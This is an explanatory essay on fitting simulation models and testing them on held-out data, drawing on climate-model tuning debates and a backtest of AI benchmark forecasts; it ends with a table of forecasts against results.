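# Validating calibrated simulation models of AI risk against held-out data

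## What it means to fit a simulation and test it on unseen data

A simulation model is a set of equations or rules that a computer runs step by step to imitate a process. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using the method just after the Second World War. Researchers now use it in fields from epidemiology to economics, often because they cannot experiment on the real system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) distinguishes two common types. An equation-based simulation applies general laws to a whole system, such as a storm. An agent-based simulation gives each individual a few local rules, with no equations for the whole system. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, the individuals are squares of two colours on a chessboard. Schelling found that even a mild preference for neighbours of the same colour produced a fully segregated board.

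Researchers have built simulations of how fast AI capabilities will grow, how often AI will cause accidents and how much it will help attackers. In many of these, the builders adjusted some numbers until the output matched past data or experimental results. How far does such a match support the simulation's explanation of events and its forecasts, and can data kept out of the fitting confirm either one?

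### Where the numbers come from

A simulation's model structure consists of its equations, rules and variables. Its parameters are the numbers in that structure that stay constant while the simulation runs. An adjustable parameter is one whose value theory does not determine, so someone has to choose or estimate it.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) uses balls dropped from a tower to explain the difference between a model's structure and its parameters. The structure is that gravity pulls a ball down and air resistance slows it, by an amount that depends on the ball's radius and density. The parameters are the acceleration due to gravity and a drag coefficient for the air. The example varies both to show the method, but physicists have measured gravity so precisely that a serious modeller would look up its value. To estimate the drag coefficient,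 the modeller starts with a wide range of values (0.2 to 2.0), measures how long some real drops take, and keeps the values for which the computed times agree with the measured ones.

This second procedure is calibration: choosing adjustable parameters so that the model's output matches data. A NASA standard, which SimTK's *Calibration* quotes, defines it in much the same way, as adjusting parameters to improve agreement with a "referent", meaning whatever the model should resemble. (Forecasters also use "calibration" for the accuracy of stated probabilities, which is a different subject.)

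When there is nothing to measure and nothing to match, the modeller has to use judgement. Simulations of AI lean on judgement heavily, and few of them mark clearly which numbers came from where. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, do mark them. Their agent-based simulation covers AI companies, their customers, regulators, funders, the press and the organisation that publishes benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). They rate each assumption behind their main result with one of three labels:

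- **Calibrated**: they fitted it to external data.
- **Anchored**: published work or data support its general shape, though not necessarily the exact number.
- **Stipulated**: it is a modelling choice, with a rationale but no direct empirical support.

Only one of the simulation's assumptions is labeled "calibrated": benchmarks with secret questions publish new scores every three rounds, where a round is about a month. Dave and colleagues took that number from the records of eight AI companies, where the median company improved its best score on a benchmark every 2.5 to 3.3 months. The companies' starting abilities are based on real test results from 2023. They assumed the weights that set how much each benchmark rewards reasoning, coding or safety, and every score in the simulation depends on those weights. They therefore present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it does not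 predict real markets.

They use "calibrated" more broadly than usual, since they measured the three-month gap directly. In the usual sense, the modeller tunes a number until the simulation's output looks right. That makes a good fit hard to interpret, because the modeller chose the number for the output it gives.

### What a good fit might support

Someone could take a calibrated model's close fit to the data as evidence that the model describes the past, that it will predict new cases, or that its mechanism is the real cause of what happened. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats description, prediction and explanation as separate aims of modelling. Description only requires a compact summary of the data, and a good fit is more or less enough to establish it. Prediction concerns cases the modeller has not seen. Explanation requires the equations to represent causes that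 are really at work, and so to give the right answer when somebody intervenes.

The falling balls show that a model can predict well and still explain wrongly. A cruder model with gravity but no air resistance, calibrated on drops of a bowling ball, predicts bowling-ball times quite well because air hardly slows so dense an object, but it gets the basketball and the baseball wrong. The National Research Council's report then adds a correction to the computed drop time, proportional to the height of the drop and larger for less dense balls. The corrected model does much better on all three balls, but it is still wrong about how things fall, because its objects never settle to a constant speed, as real objects eventually do in air. The drops used for fitting, all from 60 metres or lower, don't make this error obvious, so the report regards predictions from greater heights as suspect.

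Shmueli gives a statistical reason why a false structure can predict well. The expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

expected error = noise in the outcome + bias² + estimation variance

A model's prediction error has three parts. Noise remains even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from having the wrong structure. Estimation variance comes from setting the parameters with a limited sample, since a different sample would have given different values. Someone who wants an explanation tries to make the bias small, while someone who wants predictions tries to make the sum of bias and estimation variance small. For prediction, a structure that is too simple to be true may therefore do better than the correct one, because it needs few parameters. Del Giudice (2024) uses the term "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy" for the mistake of reading a model built for prediction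 as if it were an explanation.

A close fit can also leave the parameters undetermined. For example, a simulation might compute the yearly number of harmful incidents as the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the record shows ten incidents a year, a hundred attempts with a 10% chance of success fit it perfectly, and so do a thousand attempts with a 1% chance. Neither parameter is identifiable, meaning that the available data could not determine its value even in principle. More years of incident counts would only make the estimate of their product more precise. The difference matters to a regulator, because a rule limiting attempts to fifty a year would leave five expected incidents a year under the first pair of values and half an incident under the second.

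A model's structure and parameters are hard to judge separately. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), on social simulations that use language models, describes how calibrating the parameters presupposes an adequate structure, while the structure can be assessed only at particular parameter settings. A poor match to the data may come from bad settings, and a good match may mean that the settings are compensating for a bad structure. Where the structure is known to be inadequate, the National Research Council advises treating calibrated values as tuning knobs rather than estimates of real quantities.

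Roberts and Pashler are harsher in *How persuasive is a good fit?* They argue that knowing only that a theory with free parameters fits the data leaves out three facts: how much the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those other results, and whether the theory would have fitted any plausible result just as well. They advise working out which outcomes the theory forbids and then checking whether any of them occurred. They also report that they could find no theory in the history of psychology that was supported mainly by good fits and led to demonstrable progress.

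### Overfitting in seven points

A model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any data set, including its accidents. This leads to overfitting, where the model fits the existing data well but predicts new data poorly. Suppose a quantity rises by about one unit a year, with a measurement error of 0.2 or 0.3, and we have six yearly readings. We fit a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters and comes out as 0.14 + 0.96 × year, and a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six and can pass exactly through any six such points. We then check both against a seventh reading.

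| Year | Reading | Straight line | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.06 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.02 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.98 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.94 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 5.90 | 5.8 |
| 7 (held out) | 7.2 | 6.86 | −9.1 |

The polynomial fits the first six readings exactly, while the line misses by up to 0.28. On the seventh reading, the line misses by 0.34 and the polynomial by 16.3. The polynomial fits every wobble in the first six readings as if it were part of the pattern, and extending the curve by one year greatly magnifies those wobbles.

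Overfitting also underlies a long dispute over double-counting, the use of the same data both to calibrate a model and to support it. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober attribute the special credit that scientists give to new predictions to this risk.

### Ways of holding data out

Held-out data is data that the modeller used neither to set the model's parameters nor to choose its structure. The seventh reading was held out, so it could reveal the polynomial's flaws. There are several ways to hold data out, and they test different things.

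The modeller can set aside cases at random, or keep a representative sample for fitting and test on the rest. Lee, Taddy and Gray describe a project that calibrated computer models of how electrical circuit devices respond to radiation on a small representative sample of the physical measurements, then validated them on the remaining points. Such a split tests whether the model can fill gaps among cases like those it was fitted to, which can be a weak test. If the seventh reading in the example had come from halfway through year 3, at 3.5 on the scale, the line and the polynomial would both have predicted exactly 3.5, and the modeller could not have told which one to distrust.

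Holding out a whole group is more demanding. Fitting the model to bowling-ball drops and testing it on basketball drops is a split by group, and it exposed the missing air resistance, which more bowling-ball drops would not have revealed. For AI, a modeller might hold out every system from one company, or every accident of one type. This tests whether the model can predict a kind of case it was not fitted to, though success on one new kind does not guarantee success on the next. A softball, for example, lies between the tested balls in size and density but has a different surface, and the National Research Council's report describes how to adjust a prediction for such a difference as an open research question.

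For forecasts, the natural split is by date. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016), a review of simulations of how new products spread, recommends using earlier data only for calibration and later data only for validation. When the later data already exist, this is a backtest. For example, one could fit a curve to AI time horizons through 2024 and check it against those from 2025. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, or 80% where a source says so.) A backtest checks whether the pattern continued beyond the fitted data, where the polynomial failed.

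The modeller can also run a forward test, which means publishing a prediction and waiting for the data. The data do not exist when the prediction is made, so they cannot have influenced it.

Whichever split the modeller uses, the score means little without a baseline, a much simpler model that the simulation must beat. The National Research Council's report compares two forecasts of the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Assuming that tomorrow will be like today gives a forecast within 14°F nine times in ten, while the National Weather Service, using computational models and extra meteorological data, comes within 6°F. The more elaborate forecast therefore narrows the margin by 8°F. The report also objects to calling a model "validated" without stating the quantity predicted, the accuracy achieved and the range of conditions in which that accuracy holds.

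### How held-out data get used up

Data stay held out only as long as they influence neither the calibration nor any other choice about the model. A modeller who fits five growth curves to the early years, checks each against the later years and publishes the one that did best has used the later years to choose the model's structure, even though no parameter was adjusted to them. Similarly, the seventh reading was a fair test of both the line and the polynomial, but anyone who adopts the line because of that test needs an eighth reading to measure how well it predicts.

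Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured how large this effect can get. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them equally into a training set and a held-out set. No method can predict such labels with a true accuracy above 50%. Their imaginary analyst followed a common routine of finding attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, keeping those whose correlation also appeared in the held-out set, and combining the 500 strongest into one classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%. Using the held-out set just to check her choice of attributes had made it invalid as a test.

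Overfitting to a reused test set also happens outside synthetic experiments. In Kaggle's data-analysis contests, entrants see their scores on one fixed test set on a public leaderboard and can revise their models in response. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing those scores with results on a test set used only once frequently reveals significant overfitting.

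Dwork and colleagues also offer a remedy, in which the analyst never sees the held-out data and can only query it through a program. If the result on the training data roughly matches the held-out data, the program only confirms the match; otherwise, it returns an answer with random noise added. This prevents the overfitting in their experiment, but the guarantee assumes many cases drawn independently from the same source. The history of AI progress is a short series in which each system builds on the last, and anyone who models it has probably already seen how the recent years turned out. A backtest on those years therefore depends on how far the modeller ignored them when choosing the equations. A forward test avoids this problem if the modeller publishes the model's structure and parameters with the prediction and doesn't change them afterwards. Testing a forecast of next year's benchmark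 scores this way takes a year, and testing a forecast about a kind of accident that has never happened may mean waiting indefinitely.

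## Climate models: can the data that tuned a model also support it?

Climate forecasts extend decades ahead, so governments have to decide whether to trust the models long before the forecasts can be fully tested. The main evidence is therefore how well the models match past climate, but modellers have often adjusted them to improve that match. Scientists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether such a match counts in a model's favour.

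### How past temperatures set the strength of aerosol cooling

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and computes how heat, air and water move between the cells. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, and scientists only partly understand how they behave. Modellers therefore represent clouds with simplified formulas that contain adjustable parameters. Climate scientists usually call calibrating such parameters "tuning".

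Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, take the cooling effect of aerosols as their main example. Aerosols are small airborne particles, many of them from industry, that reflect and scatter radiation and change the properties of clouds and ice. Overall they probably cool the planet. Scientists express this effect, called the aerosol forcing, in watts per square metre, with negative values for cooling. Estimates of the forcing from physics are very uncertain, especially for the part that works through clouds, so modellers routinely try a range of values and keep those that reproduce observed temperatures.

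A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose that

warming = response × (greenhouse forcing + aerosol forcing)

where the response is the warming in degrees for each watt per square metre. Greenhouse gases have so far added 3 watts, and the planet has warmed by 1°C. An aerosol forcing of −1 with a response of 0.5 matches this exactly, but so does an aerosol forcing of −2 with a response of 1. If the greenhouse forcing then rises to 5 watts and the aerosols stay as they are, the weak-aerosol version gives 2°C of total warming and the strong-aerosol version gives 3°C. A modeller who had the response wrong could choose an aerosol forcing that hid the mistake. This can happen in real models too: Science of Doom's *Natural Variability, Attribution and Climate Models #4* (2023), a post on a climate blog, mentions one that produced the right twentieth-century temperature trend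 for the wrong reason.

Anderson and colleagues, whom Steele and Werndl quote, warned in 2003 that this practice risks circular reasoning, because scientists derive a key input from the temperature record and then test the models against that record. One precaution is to disclose what a model was tuned to match. According to Science of Doom's *Models, On – and Off – the Catwalk* (2017), the climate modeller Frédéric Hourdin and colleagues urge modelling groups to be specific about this. Otherwise readers can't tell which of a model's successes result from tuning.

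### The view that only unused data can confirm

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, stated in its 2007 report that agreement with an observation cannot build confidence in a model tuned to that observation. Its 2013 report, quoted in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016), added that quantities closely related to the tuned ones provide only weak tests. A model tuned to the global average temperature would therefore earn little credit for getting the northern hemisphere's average right.

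The philosopher John Worrall has given the most developed argument for a rule of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates it with an experiment in optics. An experimenter shines sodium light through two slits, measures the bright and dark bands that appear, and computes the light's wavelength from them. The bands now fit the wave theory with that wavelength, but they support the wavelength only assuming that light is a wave, and the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. Similarly, past temperatures might support an aerosol forcing of −1, assuming the rest of the climate model is right, without supporting the rest of the model.

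Worrall's rule explains some historical judgements well. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, could match this only by adding and adjusting extra circles in the planets' paths. In Copernicus's system, the backward motion follows from the basic idea, because the Earth passes other planets as they all orbit the sun. It therefore supported Copernicus's theory but gave little support to Ptolemy's.

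### Three points that tune two curves

But a complete ban on using data twice can't be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which someone computes a class's average test score from the students' scores. The claim about the average comes entirely from those scores, and they support it about as well as any data could.

Steele and Werndl make the general case with Bayesian reasoning, which represents confidence in a hypothesis as a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule:

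Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and Pr(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Statisticians call Pr(E | H), the probability of the evidence if H is true, the likelihood. To compare two hypotheses, we divide one instance of the rule by the other:

Pr(H₁ | E) / Pr(H₂ | E) = [Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)] × [Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₂)]

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. The formula does not depend on whether someone used E to build H₁.

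Werndl, in *What constitutes evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, applies this to two simple models, the line y = mt and the curve y = nt², each with one adjustable parameter. Suppose we have three readings, invented here for illustration, and choose m and n by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

| t | Reading | Line (m = 1.04) | Curve (n = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
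| 1 | 1.1 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.07 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.11 | 3.44 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 4 | none yet | 4.1 | 6.1 |

Both models are tuned to the three readings, and the line fits them much better. To turn this into odds, we need an assumption about measurement error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the readings are about 41 times as probable under the best line as under the best curve.

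That compares only the best version of each model. To judge the line as a structure, a Bayesian averages over all its versions, giving each the weight it had before the data came in:

Pr(E | line) = Pr(E | m₁) × Pr(m₁ | line) + Pr(E | m₂) × Pr(m₂ | line) + …

and does the same for the curve. Suppose that every value of m and of n between 0 and 2 was equally plausible at the start. The ratio then rises from 41 to about 108, because a smaller share of the curve's versions comes anywhere near the readings. Someone who began with even odds should now favour the line by 108 to 1. The same three readings also shifted probability towards values of m near 1.04, and this shift is the tuning. (The 108 depends heavily on the assumed error. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the readings would favour the line by only about 7 to 1.)

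Steele and Werndl define "double-counting I" as using data to favour some parameter values over others within one structure. "Double-counting II" is using the same data to favour one structure over another as well, which Worrall's rule forbids. They regard both as proper, because a single application of Bayes' rule does both. They agree that it would be a mistake to actually count the readings twice, which would mean multiplying by 108 a second time and would give odds of nearly 12,000 to 1.

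Suppose a fourth reading arrives, at t = 4, and it is 4.0. The line predicted 4.1 and the curve 6.1. This reading multiplies the odds by about 1,260, far more than the first three did together, and brings them to roughly 136,000 to 1. But a Bayesian who had all four readings from the start, and tuned both models to all of them, would arrive at the same odds. On this account, the fourth reading shifts the odds so much because the two models disagree widely at t = 4, and it would count just as much if it had been used for tuning.

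### When tuning data support a structure, and when they don't

Data used for tuning can favour one model structure over another in two ways. Its versions may fit the data better on average, as the line's do. Or both structures may fit equally well, but one needs parameter values that were implausible to begin with. Steele and Werndl (2016) insist in *Model tuning in engineering* that these initial plausibilities should be based on background scientific knowledge.

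Steele and Werndl (2013) find the first pattern in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared climate models that included only human influences with models that also included natural ones. Harvey and Kaufmann tried aerosol forcings from 0 to −3 and a range of values for climate sensitivity, which is the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. They checked each version against past temperatures, including the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres. Every version that fit the record acceptably included natural influences, and the aerosol forcings in those versions ran from 0 to about −1.5. The same temperature record therefore narrowed the range for aerosol forcing and gave evidence against the models with only human influences.

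Two studies by Knutti and colleagues, from 2002 and 2003, turned out differently. They used different sets of ocean models, and only the later study represented the carbon cycle explicitly. Fitting the models to past temperatures gave the same likely range in both studies for the cloud-related part of the aerosol forcing, about −1.5 to 0.2. Knutti and colleagues counted every version within a set margin of the data as fitting equally well, so the Record used to tune both models gave no reason to prefer either. Steele and Werndl say that if the 2002 model had matched the record only with a forcing between −2.7 and −1, the data would have favoured the 2003 model, because the physics made such strong cooling less plausible.

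Steele and Werndl (2016) acknowledge in *Model-Selection Theory* that Worrall's rule holds in some special cases. One is the earlier example of the line and the curve, but with no measurement error. A first reading of 1 at t = 1 fixes both m and n at 1. Both models fit it perfectly, so it can't favour either. A second reading of 2 at t = 2 then refutes the curve, which predicted 4. The first reading is used for tuning and the second for testing. With measurement error, the readings can't be divided this way, because no reading completely fixes a parameter and each new one can improve the estimate.

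The rule also gives the right answer for a model that could have matched anything, like the fifth-degree polynomial in the previous section. Werndl says that confirmation fails in this case, but that the failure doesn't make double-counting illegitimate.

A further difficulty is that scientists may have already used old evidence to judge which models are plausible. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who names a rich visitor as the most likely murderer because of an earring and some hairs at the scene. She can't then cite the earring and hairs as fresh support for her theory. Climate scientists likewise knew the temperature record when they decided which models were worth building, and they dropped many others. Steele and Werndl answer that we can still work out how plausible each model would have been without the record. They admit that this is hard, and for a model revised over many years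 it may be close to guesswork.

### Tests that correct for tuning

Because many scientists are not Bayesians, Steele and Werndl also check the rule against other statistical methods. The simplest is the classical hypothesis test. They analyse a 2007 study in which Stone and colleagues explained global temperatures from 1940 to 2005 as a sum of four known patterns, caused by greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanic particles and the sun. Stone and colleagues used the temperature record to estimate how strongly each pattern contributed. At the 95% level, the contributions of greenhouse gases, sulphates and volcanoes all differed from zero, so they rejected the simpler models that left any of these out. They used the same data for tuning and testing, and made no adjustment for this. But this kind of test assumes that some combination of the four patterns is correct, so it can't reveal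 a missing fifth influence.

Cross-validation does give unseen data a special role. The modeller leaves out one reading, tunes the model on the rest, predicts the missing reading, and repeats this for each reading. In the three-point example, tuning without the reading at t = 3 gives m = 0.98 and n = 0.51. The line predicts 2.94 and the curve predicts 4.61, while the actual reading was 3.2. Over all three rounds, the line misses by 0.19 on average and the curve by 0.86.

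Steele and Werndl conclude that cross-validation partly supports the common view. A model can be tested only against readings left out of its tuning, but every reading is used for tuning in some rounds and testing in another, and the final version is tuned to all of them. They object to the stricter practice of tuning on half the data and testing on the other half, because it measures the performance of a model tuned on half the data, while people will use one tuned on all of it.

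The Akaike information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, does without left-out data and subtracts a penalty for tuning:

estimated predictive accuracy = ln Pr(data | best-fitting version) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, brought this result into philosophy. The penalty corrects for overfitting. The line and the curve have one parameter each, so their penalties cancel out and the better fit wins.

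Steele and Werndl also work through an example where the penalty changes the result. They have six data points, a model with three parameters, and a simpler version of it with two. They use a form of the criterion for small samples, in which a lower score is better:

score = −ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1) / [n(n − p − 1)]

L is the likelihood of the model's best version, n is the number of data points and p is the number of parameters. The larger model fits very slightly better, with a first term of 3.64 against 3.65, but its penalty is 1.50 against 0.67. The simpler model therefore has the better total, 4.31 against 5.14. It also does better in cross-validation, with an average miss of 13.8 against 19.0. With enough data, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, so the Akaike penalty can stand in for a test on unseen data even though the modeller holds none back.

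A related score, the Bayesian information criterion, is designed to identify the true model rather than the best predictor, and its penalty per parameter grows with the amount of data. The choice of method therefore depends partly on the modeller's goal. Cross-validation and the Akaike criterion also assume that the data points are independent draws from one unchanging source. Yearly temperatures in a warming world don't fit that description well, so a model that scores well on the past record won't necessarily predict a hotter climate well.

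### Why a successful prediction can still count for more

Hitchcock and Sober support their argument about overfitting with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, about two scientists with the same data, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny built her theory on the first part of the data and then predicted the rest accurately, while Annie used all the data to build hers. If they arrived at the same theory, or if we can compute an Akaike score for each theory, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if we know neither the theories nor how they were built, Annie may have fitted hers to noise in the data. Penny probably didn't, because a theory fitted to noise in the first part would have predicted the rest badly. Her success is therefore evidence that her theory will predict new data better than Annie's.

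On this argument, prediction matters because it is evidence that a model was built carefully, and we need that evidence only when we can't inspect the work directly. Outsiders seldom know how many structures and settings the builders of a large simulation tried and abandoned, so the argument should apply to many large simulations. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each of their cases.

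*Model Tuning and Predictivism* (Frisch 2014) replies to Steele and Werndl. Frisch rejects both the ban on evaluating a model with its tuning data and their claim that tuning is just ordinary hypothesis testing. He argues that in some cases, including climate tuning, a successful prediction confirms a model more than a fit to known data does, and he offers a Bayesian version of this claim. Steele and Werndl later moved some way towards such worries, writing that when modellers add an adjustment merely to compensate for errors elsewhere in a model, the better fit has to be weighed against the loss of physical plausibility. The remaining disagreement seems fairly small. A Bayesian who knew every prior probability and every discarded version of a model might not need to give predictions the extra weight that Frisch does, but nobody assessing a real climate model knows all that.

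Fitting a theory to existing data may even have an advantage over predicting new data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that existing data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to find it, while data collected before the theory existed can't have been manipulated to fit it.

### Better than a rival, or good enough for a forecast

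Suppose the fourth reading in the example had been 5.1 instead of 4.0. It would have fallen about halfway between the two predictions, and the odds would still favour the line by about 65 to 1. Yet the line would have missed by almost 1, over three times the assumed measurement error. A forecast for t = 5 would need a third model, because neither of these could be trusted. The odds only compare the line with the curve and don't show that the line is good enough for any particular use.

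No climate model is correct in every detail, so Steele and Werndl follow the philosopher Wendy Parker in asking whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose. One example is predicting the change in average surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 degrees, under a given path of emissions. The purpose also determines which data are relevant. Past rainfall, for example, is relevant to that forecast only if scientists understand how rainfall and temperature are connected.

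To support a model M on its own, and not merely against one rival, the evidence must be more probable if M is adequate than if it isn't:

Pr(E | M) / Pr(E | not M) > 1

"Not M" covers every alternative to M, including models nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl call these unspecified alternatives the "catch-all". Nobody can easily say how probable the past temperature record would be if one of them were true, and without at least a rough figure the ratio has no definite value. Knutti and colleagues seem to have thought they could judge this probability. Their 2003 model was meant to forecast warming up to 2100. It matched past surface and ocean temperatures very well when it could easily have failed to, and they apparently took this as support for the forecast.

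Stainforth and colleagues (2007) would disagree. They describe the future climate as "a never before experienced state of the system" and conclude that scientists can neither calibrate a model for it nor confirm that the forecasts are useful. One reason for caution is that climate models reproduce changes in temperature much better than temperatures themselves, which they get wrong by several degrees in many regions. Many climate scientists suspect that the models leave out important processes that could matter more as the planet warms. Steele and Werndl don't decide between the two views.

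They point out that testing a model on held-out data from the past would not be enough to show that it can predict future warming. A modeller could tune aerosol forcing on temperatures up to 1960 and test the model on later decades. Success would be good evidence that the model can describe the twentieth century. But if warming in 2100 depends on processes that hardly affected the twentieth century, a model without them could pass this test and still get 2100 wrong.

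## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores, tested on later AI models

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores can be checked much sooner than climate forecasts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six simple forecasting methods by fitting each to older AI models and checking it on newer ones. It also gave forecasts for January 2026, so the work has been through both a backtest and a forward test.

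### From a release date to a benchmark score

Each method starts from one of two facts about a language model: its release date, or the logarithm of the computing power that its developer used to train it. The two simplest methods go straight from there to the benchmark score:

score = σ(a × input + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its curve is S-shaped, so scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off near 100%.

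The other four methods go through a measure of general capability. A straight line leads from the input to the capability score, and an S-curve leads from there to the benchmark:

capability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One is the Elo rating, a chess-style score that the website Chatbot Arena calculates from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. The other is the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, a weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They fitted the S-curve to all models, but the line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten (or, for forecasts from computing power, no model with less of it).

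The direct methods therefore have two adjustable parameters for each benchmark, a and b. The other methods have four, though c and d are the same for all benchmarks, and the principal component also needs weights. Some choices are assumptions, including the S-shape and a ceiling of 100% on most benchmarks.

Substituting the line into the S-curve gives score = σ(ec × input + ed + f), which is the direct method's curve with a = ec and b = ed + f. Using general capability as an intermediate step therefore can't change the shape of the forecast, only the data used to estimate its parameters. Benchmark scores and dates alone would identify only the product ec, much as the incident counts in the first section identified only attempts multiplied by success rate. With Elo ratings, the modeller can estimate c and e separately, and a model with a rating can help to estimate c even if nobody has run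 it on the benchmark.

### The backtest

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models from a public leaderboard and split them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then to the first three and predicted the fourth. They did this for each of six benchmarks, which test skills ranging from following instructions to graduate-level science.

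One version of the test covers only the S-curve. It takes the later models' capability scores as known and predicts their benchmark scores from them. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight) was 0.068 for the first principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for log computing power and 0.146 for release date. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.068 is a typical miss of about 7 percentage points, such as predicting 52% for a model that scores 45%.

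Whether an error of 7 points is good depends on the benchmark. On the science questions (GPQA), every model in the leaderboard data scored between 23% and 38%, so always guessing 30% would have missed by at most 8 points. On the instruction-following test, scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a constant guess would have done badly. Pimpale and colleagues compare their methods with one another but not with a constant guess. Some of the scores also could not be predicted by any method based on general capability. For example, Qwen2-72B scored 38% in mathematics and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1%, presumably because of a problem with the format or grading of the answers.

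The 0.068 is also not really a forecasting error, because this version of the test measures how well the curve fills in a missing score for an existing model. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of the principal component so that it couldn't help predict itself. But the component still uses a later model's scores on the other five benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists.

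The second version predicts the benchmark score from the date or computing power alone and counts only errors on frontier models.

| Route to the benchmark score | From log computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Compared with forecasting directly from release date, going through a capability score cut the error from 0.125 to 0.095 or 0.082, depending on the score. When the forecast started from computing power, going through Elo gave a much larger error than the direct route. This would have been hard to predict from the quality of the fit, because all four straight lines fit the frontier models closely, with an R² above 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each test group contained few frontier models, so these errors are noisy, and a different set of models might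 have changed the ranking.

### Choosing a method by its backtest score

Picking the method with the lowest error in a backtest makes that method's error look too small. If six methods all had a true error of 0.10, and a backtest measured each with independent random noise of about 0.02, the best of the six would on average appear to have an error of 0.075. This is a mild form of the effect that Dwork and colleagues produced with their coin-flip labels. In the actual backtest, the six methods share test data, so their measured errors rise and fall together, which probably shrinks the effect.

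Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from release date through Elo, which came second in the backtest. They chose it because developers no longer disclose the computing power behind most frontier models, and some of those models lack the benchmark scores that the principal component needs. They might well have chosen this route whatever the backtest had shown, so selection probably made its backtest result of 0.095 look only slightly better than it should.

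The bigger problem is that the backtest differed from the forecasts in its models, tasks and time span. It covered openly available models answering questions, and some of its test windows were as short as two months. The forecasts looked eleven months ahead and covered the leading companies' models working as agents, which use tools over many steps. Elo also sometimes ranks agents poorly. In tests with the same simple set-up, GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) had Elo ratings of 1285 and 1284, but they solved 21% and 33% of the problems on one coding benchmark. No curve based on Elo can predict both scores accurately. Only the forward test could give a clean estimate of the error in these forecasts.

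### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from public code repositories, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1.

An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, instructions and number of attempts it gets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple program and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own runs and a high-elicitation forecast that also used the best public results. For RE-Bench, they had only low-elicitation data.

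In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey that covered the same benchmarks. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people gave predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Median survey forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
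|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

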